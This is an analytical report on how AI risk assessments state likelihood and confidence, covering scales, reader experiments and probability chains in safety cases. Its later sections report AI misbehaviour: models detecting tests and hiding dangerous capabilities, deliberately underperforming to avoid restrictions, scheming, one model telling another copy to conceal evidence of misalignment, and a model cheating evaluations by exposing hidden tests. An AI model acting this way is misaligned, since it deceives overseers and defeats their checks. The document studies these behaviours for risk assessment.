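| Scheme | Likelihood separate from confidence? | Overlaps or gaps | Both in one sentence? |
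|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes | Ranges overlap | Yes, though authors usually give only one |
| US intelligence | Yes | Ranges meet at their ends; no term below 1% or above 99% | No |
| UK yardstick | Yes, through another scale | Gaps of five percentage points | No rule in the yardstick |
| EFSA | No, a single probability covers both | Ranges meet at their ends | Does not arise |

None of the four scales is much use for very small probabilities. A catastrophe with a 1-in-200 chance each year is a hundred times as likely as one with a 1-in-20,000 chance, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "almost impossible" on EFSA's and a "remote chance" on the yardstick, while the American scale has no term for either. For probabilities this small, authors need to give numbers or say that they can't.

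### One AI claim under four schemes

The claim that AI assistance helps novices with dangerous biology is too vague to rate, because it doesn't specify which novices, which tasks or what the help is compared with. A chapter team could narrow it to the claim that novices who use a leading chatbot are more likely to complete a standard laboratory task with a harmless virus than novices who use only a search engine.

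Suppose the team has one randomised trial with 100 volunteers. Twenty of the 50 people with the chatbot complete the task, and so do 15 of the 50 without it. The difference of 10 percentage points could easily be chance: a standard 95% interval runs from about 9 points in favour of the search engine to about 29 in favour of the chatbot. A statistician with no prior leaning either way would calculate a probability of about 85% that the chatbot helps. But there are also two smaller studies, one of which found no benefit, and all the volunteers in the trial came from a single university. The team lowers its estimate to 78% and considers anything from 60% to 90% defensible. (All these figures are invented.)

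Under the IPCC's scheme, the team might rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as medium. The scheme has no rule for this combination, so the team could report just those two ratings or write "AI assistance helps novices with the task (low confidence)". It would normally leave out the likelihood, because the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not.

An American analyst would write that AI assistance is likely to help novices with the task, then add in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because the judgement rests mainly on one trial. Her British colleague would do much the same, but his estimate of 78% falls in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely", so he would have to choose one of them.

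At EFSA, experts would write that they are 60–90% certain that AI assistance helps. None of the nine terms on EFSA's scale covers that range. "Likely" starts at 66%, and "about as likely as not to likely" would widen the range to 33–90%, so it is better to give the numbers.

All four versions are honest, but a minister could draw opposite conclusions from them. "Low confidence" sounds as if AI probably doesn't help, while "likely" sounds as if it probably does, which is what the team believes. The IPCC version omits the probability that would show this, which seems to me too great a loss for a risk of this kind. People usually defend the omission by saying that a probability from a single trial looks more certain than it is. EFSA's range avoids this problem because it shows both which way the team leans and how unsure it is.

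The next table shows the terms for four different estimates under each scheme. The IPCC terms apply only if the evidence is good enough to state a likelihood.

| Estimate | IPCC | US intelligence | UK yardstick | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 78% | Likely | Likely | In a gap | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |
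| 92% | Very likely | Very likely | In a gap | Very likely |

The IPCC and EFSA could also describe a 60% probability as "more likely than not". But a chapter by former intelligence analysts could still call a 60% estimate "likely" while one by former climate scientists called it "about as likely as not", and their editors would wrongly think the chapters disagreed.

The schemes differ more on whether AI makes it easier for a novice to produce a virus that could start an epidemic, a question that worries governments. No ethical trial can test this directly, so the team must rely on harmless tasks, test scores and expert opinion. IPCC authors might stop at "limited evidence, low agreement". American and British analysts could still give a likelihood and explain their low confidence. EFSA's experts would give a very wide probability range or call the question inconclusive.

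Developers often write that they "cannot rule out" such help, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. None of the scales includes that phrase, and it fits any probability above zero. It can justify stricter safeguards, but it barely helps a reader compare two models. "We put the probability between 5% and 40%" would be just as cautious and much more informative.

### The dispute over two scales

Critics of the IPCC's approach object that nobody has defined how confidence and likelihood relate. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes the criticism that the distinctions between the three sets of terms (for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remain unclear. According to *Uncertainty*, the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn argued in 2015 that the concepts of risk and uncertainty behind the IPCC's reports were also unclear.

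The finding on phishing shows what the critics mean. Suppose Bengio and colleagues had written that AI "very likely" contributed to the rise (low confidence). "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90% on the IPCC's scale. An official might lower that figure because the evidence is weak, or she might keep it and take "low confidence" as a warning that the next study could change it. Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out treating confidence as a second probability, but they don't say which reading is right.

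She also can't rank the finding against others. If another chapter calls a different effect "likely (high confidence)", she can't tell from the labels which effect is more firmly established. The phishing finding has the higher probability, but the other has the better evidence. Someone with money to deal with only one of the two problems needs a way to weigh probability against evidence, which the labels don't provide.

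The same doubt may also be counted twice. A careful team may lower its probability because the sources are poor, then add "low confidence" for the same reason. An official reading the assessment may then lower the probability again.

In *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (2018), Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a solution in which the width of a stated probability range depends on the confidence level. The same evidence can support a narrow range with low confidence and a wider one with high confidence. For example, a person may guess that a stranger is 40 to 42 years old but would bet a large sum only on 30 to 55. Each wider range must contain the narrower ones. Confidence is still not a probability, so the proposal is compatible with the 2010 note.

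For phishing, to use illustrative figures, the writers might put the probability that AI contributed at 90–100% with low confidence, 75–100% with medium confidence and 55–100% with high confidence. The official then knows that the 90% in "very likely (low confidence)" is the bottom of a range that the evidence barely supports, and that the writers would firmly defend only "more likely than not". She can also see that the other effect, rated "likely (high confidence)", is better established even though "very likely" sounds stronger, because its high-confidence range is 66–100% and the range for phishing at that level is 55–100%.

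The official can also choose the range that suits her decision. For a cheap campaign to warn people about phishing emails, the narrow range may be enough. Before she spends a large budget on the assumption that AI is responsible, she should check whether the decision still makes sense at 55%. Hill has developed this idea into a theory of decision-making in which higher stakes call for more confidence.

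The proposal's weakness is that writers have to set the ranges by judgment. The incident reports on phishing don't establish that the lower end should be 55% rather than 45% or 65%, and a cautious chapter team will state wider ranges than a bold one. Teams with different habits would therefore still be inconsistent, but numbers would make the inconsistency easier to find. If two chapters draw very different ranges from the same studies, an editor can ask both teams to explain, while "medium confidence" in both chapters might hide the difference.

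Three ranges for every finding would also clutter a summary. It would be simpler for all chapters to state only the range their writers hold with high confidence. This is close to EFSA's practice and would answer most of the critics' complaint, but it leaves out the writers' best estimate. A range of 55–100% doesn't show the official that the writers think the true figure is probably near the top, so the headline would need to include that estimate next to the range.

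Neither version helps with findings that have no probability. *Uncertainty* objects more broadly that scholarship tends to drop out of the IPCC's key findings when it is hard to grade. Its examples include interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge, which may hold essential insights into how societies can adapt. An AI assessment could leave out long interviews with people who depend on chatbot companions for the same reason, because the interviews explain how dependence develops without showing how common it is. The 2010 note does let a team report evidence and agreement for such work without stating a level of confidence. Editors would have to accept those ratings in a summary, alongside findings with a percentage.

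## How readers and authors understand the words

A scale defines what the writers of an assessment mean by "likely", but readers who see the definition on page 5 may still give the word their own usual meaning on page 80. When psychologists tested this with sentences from climate and intelligence reports, many readers misjudged what the writers meant, even when they could open the definition with one click.

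### Readers of IPCC reports

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, then gave the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

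One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range that fell inside it. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
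|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the words appeared without numbers, the typical volunteer took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Volunteers erred towards 50%, so they understated the IPCC's confidence most when its forecasts were firmest.

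The table of definitions helped only a little. Among people who saw just the sentences, 6% of the ranges they gave for these four terms lay wholly inside the IPCC's, compared with about 14% among people who also had the table. Putting numbers in the sentences helped more, but even with the IPCC's range on the screen, 41% of best estimates fell outside it, compared with 53% without the numbers. Some of this error may come from the sentences themselves. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, which makes it easy to lose track of which event the sentence is about.

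A campus sample is weak evidence about readers in the rest of the world, so the group repeated the test on a much larger scale. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises the survey, which he and his colleagues published in 2014. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight IPCC sentences in one of 17 languages. One condition followed the IPCC's usual practice, with the table of definitions available separately, and the other showed the numerical range beside the term every time.

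| Term | Estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning, table available | Estimates that matched, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Readers in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the range doubled or nearly doubled how often their interpretations of the two extreme terms matched it, and brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together. This matters for a document like the IPCC's report, which has readers in every UN member state. Harris and colleagues (2013) had found in *Lost in translation?* that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were, and varied more.

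### Where to put the numbers

The experiments on IPCC sentences did not show whether the IPCC's overlapping ranges caused part of the trouble. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, instead used the American intelligence scale, whose ranges meet only at their ends. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from intelligence reports, one of which called it very likely that the situation in Afghanistan would deteriorate. Some participants were given no definitions. The others could click on a link to the table, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the term.

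The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The next table also includes an earlier survey by Budescu's group (2012), which Wintle and colleagues use for comparison.

| Format | Average overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Best estimates inside the official range (Wintle and colleagues) | Best estimates inside the official range (2012 survey, IPCC terms) |
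|---|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 32% | 59% | 21% |
| Table of definitions | 39% | 64% | 19% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% | Not tested |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 30% |

A separate table had little or no effect in either study, mainly because people didn't look at it. In the 2019 experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 47% of those with the link opened the table at least once, and they used it for only two of the eight statements on average. Even these participants reached an overlap of only 44%. Wintle and colleagues also report that participants in the 2014 survey opened the IPCC's table about one time in eight.

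The good result for brackets is limited because someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" can copy the numbers into the answer box without thinking about them. The experiment also didn't test whether readers would make better decisions. Still, a reader who copies the right range at least has it in mind, which the other formats didn't achieve.

Newer data suggest that the words have not become any clearer. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski, 2026) reports the results of an online quiz with over 5,000 participants. The numbers they gave varied most for "realistic possibility", which British intelligence analysts define as 40–50%. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. They chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but they were probably more interested in probability words than most readers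 of a government report.

Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to suit the readers. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the four terms meant to them in everyday use, then set the boundaries where agreement was greatest. When they rescored the British and Australian answers against these boundaries, about 40% matched, compared with 26% against the IPCC's. However, in one version "likely" covers 40–75%, so an assessment could call an event likely while giving it less than an even chance. Wintle and colleagues point out that everyday usage also has few words for extreme probabilities, and a document about catastrophic risk needs such words. It is simpler to keep a sensible scale and print the numbers.

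### The IPCC's own authors

Authors should know their scale better than the public does. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested this in 2018 by surveying experts writing for the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. Of those they contacted, 346 opened the survey, and 184 answered a question about how well they knew the 2010 guidance note.

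| Discipline | Answers on familiarity | Familiar or very familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 45 | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 29 | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 52 | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 28 | 64% | 50% |

The figure for physical scientists represents 14 of 16 people. A standard 95% interval for a group this small runs from about 64% to 97%, so their lead over the social scientists could be partly due to chance. But the physical and earth scientists are ahead in both columns, which fits the history of the scale. In 2007, the physical science volume was already using likelihood terms, while the mitigation volume deliberately did not. All the disciplines found the note about equally clear and useful, so difficulty understanding it doesn't explain why the others ignored it.

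Kause and colleagues then asked for the range of probabilities that best fitted "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high confidence and with medium confidence. With high confidence, half of the ranges for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell inside the IPCC's. With medium confidence, the shares dropped to 18% and 20%. The test was strict: an author who answered 60–80% for "likely" failed because the IPCC's range starts at 66%. There is also little guidance on likelihoods given with medium confidence. Neither point excuses the result for "likely" with high confidence, where half the ranges from people who write these reports fell outside the definition.

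When the confidence was medium, authors moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%. They were treating weak evidence as a reason to change the probability, so counting the same doubt twice is a problem in practice.

Authors also often did not follow the rule against stating a level of confidence when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Only 12% of the experts declined to give one.

Experts who worked in several disciplines did better. Of the 39 who named several, 8% got none of eight ranges right, compared with 29% of the 111 who named only one. Perhaps people who have had to explain themselves to those in other disciplines have learned to check what words mean, although the survey can't show that this is the reason.

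### Computer scientists, economists and lawyers

None of this research compared computer scientists, economists and lawyers, who write most of an AI risk assessment. The IPCC survey would have counted economists among the social scientists, and it had no separate groups for computer scientists or lawyers. Still, it would be surprising if these three professions agreed on what the words mean more than climate scientists do, since climate scientists share a written scale.

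Suppose three chapter teams each believe that something has a 60% chance of happening. The lawyers may call it "likely", because in most civil cases a claimant has to show only that a claim is more probable than not. The economists, who are used to seeing forecasts fail, write that it "may" happen. The computer scientists have just seen AI reach a benchmark two years earlier than expected, and write that it "will likely" happen soon. The summary then ranks three equally likely risks in an order that nobody intended. Without a scale, an editor can't easily catch this, and readers of the two international reports on AI are in the same position as the Illinois volunteers who saw only the sentences.

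A confidence scale would not suit every chapter equally well. One IPCC author objected to the survey itself, asking, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Another complained of having to use the confidence terms for findings about values and human choice. An AI assessment will have more such findings than a climate assessment, and leaving the label off them is better than having each team change its meaning to fit.

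Language models, which teams may also use for drafting, are not a safe way to pick the words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts about subjects such as floods and cancer, having them choose among the IPCC's seven main likelihood terms. A model usually chose the same term for a repeated forecast. But the terms did not rise reliably with the probability, so a model might use a stronger term for the less probable of two events. The models were worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. Most of the nine were small, and current systems may do better, but an editor who checks only for consistency can miss a mistake that a model makes every time.

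### "Unlikely" and "cannot be excluded"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead readers to different conclusions. The IPCC's scale uses negative terms for everything below one in three. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) explains that such terms draw readers' attention to reasons why an event won't happen. People asked to complete the sentence "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" give reasons why there won't be one, such as a dry year. If the sentence refers to a small probability of a flood instead, they think of reasons why there might be one, such as heavy rain. The effect doesn't depend on the prefix "un-", because "the likelihood is low" also makes people think of reasons against.

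Choosing a positive or negative phrase for the same probability can change decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its success was "quite uncertain", although a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. In their own experiment, readers disagreed more about the negative terms. The standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

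For AI, the direction of the wording matters most when a harm is unlikely but severe. Two accurate sentences can then draw a reader's attention to different things. "It is unlikely that the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus" prompts a minister to think about what would stop the novice, while "There is a small chance that it would" prompts her to think about the virus.

"Cannot be excluded", like developers' "cannot rule out", has the opposite effect, because it makes readers think of the event however improbable it is. Budescu's and Wintle's groups did not include the phrase in their experiments, so it is unclear how much it affects readers of risk assessments. But a report that calls one danger "unlikely" and another "not excluded" could easily make the second seem greater even if its authors think it is the smaller of the two.

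### False precision

Many experts dislike printing probabilities because a number looks like the result of a calculation. The concern is reasonable in AI, where "a 70% chance by 2030" often comes from a discussion among several informed people. Canadian intelligence analysts raised the same concern when their unit began putting numbers next to its probability words in 2004. They objected to percentages in particular, so the unit used scores out of ten.

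There is some evidence that people use words rather than numbers to express uncertainty when they know little. In experiments reported in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2019), participants tended to use words for uncertainty due to gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for uncertainty about how often something happens. But the difference shrank greatly when the researchers held the precision of the information constant. Participants wanted to express vagueness, and a wide numerical range can do that as well as a word.

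Readers take precision at face value, which is the objectors' best argument. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" gave ranges of their own that were about 23 points wide, while those who saw a narrower range gave ranges about 11 points wide. If the evidence didn't justify the narrower range, the second group would have come away too sure. This is a reason to avoid single figures and tight ranges that nobody can defend, but not a reason to use words alone, which can leave readers less sure than the writer intended. A quarter of Budescu and colleagues' readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70% in a statement about past temperatures, and the researchers doubt that any IPCC author meant that.

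Authors may also fear for their reputation if a printed number later looks wrong. The evidence is mixed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who had given a low probability to something that then happened kept more credibility if they had used a number. If the event did not happen, they kept more credibility with words. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. The study also found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly, while numbers were better at conveying the probability itself. This favours numbers for authors who are supposed to inform governments without advising them.

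The Canadian unit kept using numbers for eight years. According to Wintle and colleagues, the head of the trial reported that the analysts got used to them and that people paid more attention to the judgements. He was describing his own project and had no comparison group, so this shows only that the resistance can fade.

Some authors see no problem with the existing terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma, covering the 2014 survey for the news site SciDev.Net, quote an IPCC author who said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". Government delegates may well know the scale better than the public, and the reader experiments did not test them separately. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that delegates understood the terms, because an official who takes "very likely" to mean 70% would find the sentence clear and have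 no reason to object.

### A rule for print

The experiments support printing a range directly after the likelihood term wherever it appears in a finding, including in the summary. The document should keep a table of definitions for the authors, but the table can't replace the printed ranges. Each range should show both ends. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which readers stayed closer to the intended meaning of "likely" when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw "> 66%".

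The range can be narrower than the one in the table if the evidence allows it, as Budescu recommends, so one finding might be "likely (66–90%)" and another "likely (75–85%)". A chapter team that can't defend any range should describe the evidence instead of writing "likely".

Each confidence label should apply to one claim, about an event that readers could recognise if it happened. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives the example of an IPCC sentence that made two claims before ending with "(medium confidence)": that the levels of warming that would trigger tipping points were uncertain, and that the risk of crossing them rose with temperature. Readers could not tell whether the label applied to both claims or only the second.

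The studies of negative wording support stating the chance that a serious but improbable harm will happen. A chapter team could write (the figures here are invented): "There is a small chance (2–8%) that an attacker will disable these safeguards within a year, and a 92–98% chance that none will." The second half restates the first to keep it from sounding alarming.

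## Carrying confidence from technical findings to impact estimates

Economists who estimate how many jobs AI will replace have to make assumptions about its future abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that many disagreements among economists come from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. If the chapter on capabilities leaves that question open, even good economic analysis in the chapter on jobs can't settle it. Large job losses may be "likely (66–90%)" if AI reaches a certain level of ability, but much less likely once the writers allow for the chance that it won't.

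### Chains of likely claims

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a simple formula from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) for tracing a danger from an AI model to the people it harms. The assessor multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it.

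Suppose an assessment contains these three claims:

- By 2028, an AI model will be able to break into hospital computer systems without expert help.
- If such a model exists, criminals will use it against hospitals.
- If criminals use it against hospitals, at least one large hospital will have to turn away emergency patients for a week.

Three chapter teams each call their own claim "likely", which means 66–100% on the IPCC's scale. At the bottom of that range, out of 100 possible futures, the model exists in 66, criminals use it in about 44 of those 66, and a hospital turns patients away in about 29 of those 44. At the top, all three happen in all 100. The probability that all three happen is therefore 29–100%. No term on the scale covers that range, and calling the outcome "likely" in a summary would be a stronger claim than the three teams' findings support.

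| Links in the chain | Lowest probability if every link is "likely" | Lowest probability if every link is "very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 90% |
| 2 | 44% | 81% |
| 3 | 29% | 73% |
| 5 | 13% | 59% |

A chain of three equally probable links supports a "likely" conclusion only if each has a probability of at least 87%.

A range of 29–100% is correct but not very informative, because both ends are extreme cases. Murray and colleagues narrow such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each link at random from the experts' estimates, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If every value from 66% to 100% is equally probable for the hospital claims, and the computer draws each link's value independently, the average result is 57%. Nine in ten results fall between 40% and 79%, and only about 22% reach 66%. But "likely" doesn't imply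 that all values in its range are equally probable, so the teams would have to agree on that assumption first. The estimates also come mostly from experts' forecasts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) predicts that early risk models will rely heavily on expert judgement until tests and experiments can replace some of it.

A probability also needs a unit, such as one attempt or one year. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds during the year. A technical chapter could therefore accurately call success "very unlikely" for a single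 attempt, while the chapter on impacts called it "likely" over a year. Multiplying the two figures would give a meaningless result, because the yearly figure is already calculated from the chance per attempt.

The probabilities of separate routes to the same harm add rather than multiply. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000. It allots half of that, 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an AI agent covertly works against people's intentions. The sum of these two limits caps the total probability whether or not the dangers are independent.

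One level further down, the limits don't yet add up. Scheming could harm people through the product code the agent writes or through its direct actions on RobotCorp's systems. The limit for product code alone is 1 in 40,000, which uses up the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for direct actions. According to the safety case, the allocations at this level are still open. But in a long assessment, different teams may write the total and its parts without anyone checking that they match.

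### Claims that do not build on one another

The probabilities of the hospital claims can be multiplied because each claim assumes that the previous one is true. Chapter teams often state their claims without this condition, and then the individual probabilities are not enough to calculate the probability that all the claims are true.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a developer who promises to take an AI system offline within seven days if it enables a new kind of cyberattack. Staff must detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and switch the system off within one more day. Suppose staff have an 80% chance of meeting each deadline. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all three deadlines is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

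If three claims each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the claims are related. It is 40% if no two claims ever fail together, because one of them then fails in 60 of 100 possible futures. It is 80% if all three always fail together, because they then fail in the same 20 futures.

Barrett and colleagues call the calculation behind the 40% the "sum of doubts", because it subtracts every claim's doubt from 100%. The result is a lower bound whether or not the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. Adding the doubts can double-count a future in which two claims fail, so the result can be too low but never too high. The bound is useful here because independence is hard to defend. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the same people, budget and research may support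 the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown.

Barrett and colleagues' fragment of a safety case has seven parts, including the assumptions that connect the claims. They calculated that a developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each part to reach 95% overall. With each part at 95%, the overall probability would be 70% if the parts were independent and could be as low as 65% if they weren't. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the parts, and the full safety case is much longer than the fragment.

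The calculation also produces lower confidence for more thorough arguments. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a team that lists seven assumptions will seem less sure than one that lists three and leaves the other four unwritten. Barrett and colleagues mention that assessors can raise the result by hand to reward a more detailed argument, but they recognise that this is subjective. When two chapters report different levels of confidence, it is better to compare their lists of assumptions before their numbers.

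### Shared assumptions and doubts counted twice

Claims in different chapters of an AI assessment are rarely independent, because many of them depend on how fast AI improves. For example, the chapters on jobs, cyberattacks and biology might each make a claim with a probability of 80%. If all three claims are true if progress continues and false if it stalls, the chance that all three are true is also 80%. Multiplying the probabilities as if the claims were independent would give 51%.

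Treating safeguards as independent when they share a weakness understates the risk. If three safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If they always fail together because the same trick defeats them all, the chance is 20%. The benefit of layering safeguards therefore depends on how differently they work, which their individual success rates don't measure.

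Experts' errors can be related too. In the hospital example, the simulation drew each link separately. If the same experts estimated all three links and tend to overrate AI, their estimates will probably all be too high. In the extreme case, where all three links always have the same value, nine in ten results fall between 31% and 95%, compared with 40% and 79% when the links are drawn separately. Murray and colleagues believe their simulations allow firm conclusions about overall risk, even though it is hard to be sure of many steps at once. That depends on whether the simulations account for related errors, because running more simulations doesn't correct a false assumption of independence.

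Teams can also count the same doubt more than once. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a capability will exist, an 80% chance of misuse if it does, and an 80% chance of serious harm if someone misuses it. The overall chance of serious harm from misuse is about 45%. But the team writing about misuse may have already allowed for the doubt about capability and written 56%, which is 70% of 80%. The team writing about harm may have allowed for both earlier doubts and written 45%. An editor who takes these figures for conditional probabilities and multiplies all three gets 18%. An editor can also make the opposite mistake and report an 80% chance of serious harm without saying that the figure assumes misuse.

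Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to evaluate and report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from that of its condition. They recommend considering this especially when the consequences are severe and the effect is well understood but its cause is doubtful. A chapter team could write: "There is a 10% chance that such a model will exist by 2028. If it does, serious harm is very likely (90–95%)." Giving only the combined probability of about 9% would hide how little could be done to prevent the harm once the model existed.

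### When tests find nothing

A chain can also begin with a finding that a capability is absent. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They write in their executive summary that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

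How much a clean test result should reassure a reader depends on how often the test misses a dangerous capability. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has such a capability, and the test never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. A test that catches 90% of them would miss 20, so 820 models would pass, and 2.4% of those would have the capability. If the test caught only half, 900 models would pass, and 11% of those would have it.

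| Chance of the capability before the test | After a clean test that catches 90% of cases | After a clean test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of calculation, known as Bayesian updating, for combining experts' judgement with limited data such as a new model evaluation. It is difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows the detection rate well. Repeating the test may not help. A second clean result from a test that catches half of the cases would lower the 11% to 6% if the two tests were independent, but the figure stays at 11% if a model recognises both as tests and hides the capability each time.

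Other evidence from Bengio and colleagues partly reconciles their two statements. They report that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to obstacles. Models also couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. Researchers have seen models deliberately score badly when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. An agent that fails halfway through an ordinary task usually has no such information, so its failure is more likely to be genuine.

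Loss of control would also require several capabilities at once, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to regain control. This helps the case for safety, because the lack of any one of them would prevent loss of control. If each has an 11% chance of being present but hidden, the chance that all of them are is at most 11% and may be far lower.

The evidence still doesn't justify an unqualified "lack". Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities would be enough, so it isn't clear what threshold the systems fall short of. They also report that models which show worrying behaviour usually fail in basic ways or get caught, but people can only count the cases they notice. They are more careful in the section on loss of control, where they write that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities,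 "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". The IPCC's rules would require a qualifier on that sentence too.

It also needs a date, because the evidence ends in December 2025. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had told METR about incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions). OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring its own use of its models. Most of the evidence about evading oversight in Bengio and colleagues' report came from laboratory experiments. These incidents weaken the argument that such behaviour is confined to artificial settings.

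The findings don't show that anyone lost control, since OpenAI noticed the behaviour and reported it. METR takes this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour, such as systematically seeking power. But a company that catches clumsy deception may still miss skilful deception, so a lack of reported incidents, like a passed test, may not show that a model is safe. METR acknowledges this and writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

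### A firm judgement without a firm measurement

METR also tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

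| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels.

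A rough measurement can support a firm judgement if every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. A doctor with a bad thermometer can still rule out a fever if it shows 36°C and is never wrong by more than a degree. The time horizons don't support a firm judgement, because the plausible values include 11,400 hours. That is more than five years of full-time work, and a model that could complete tasks of that length might well automate a great deal of research.

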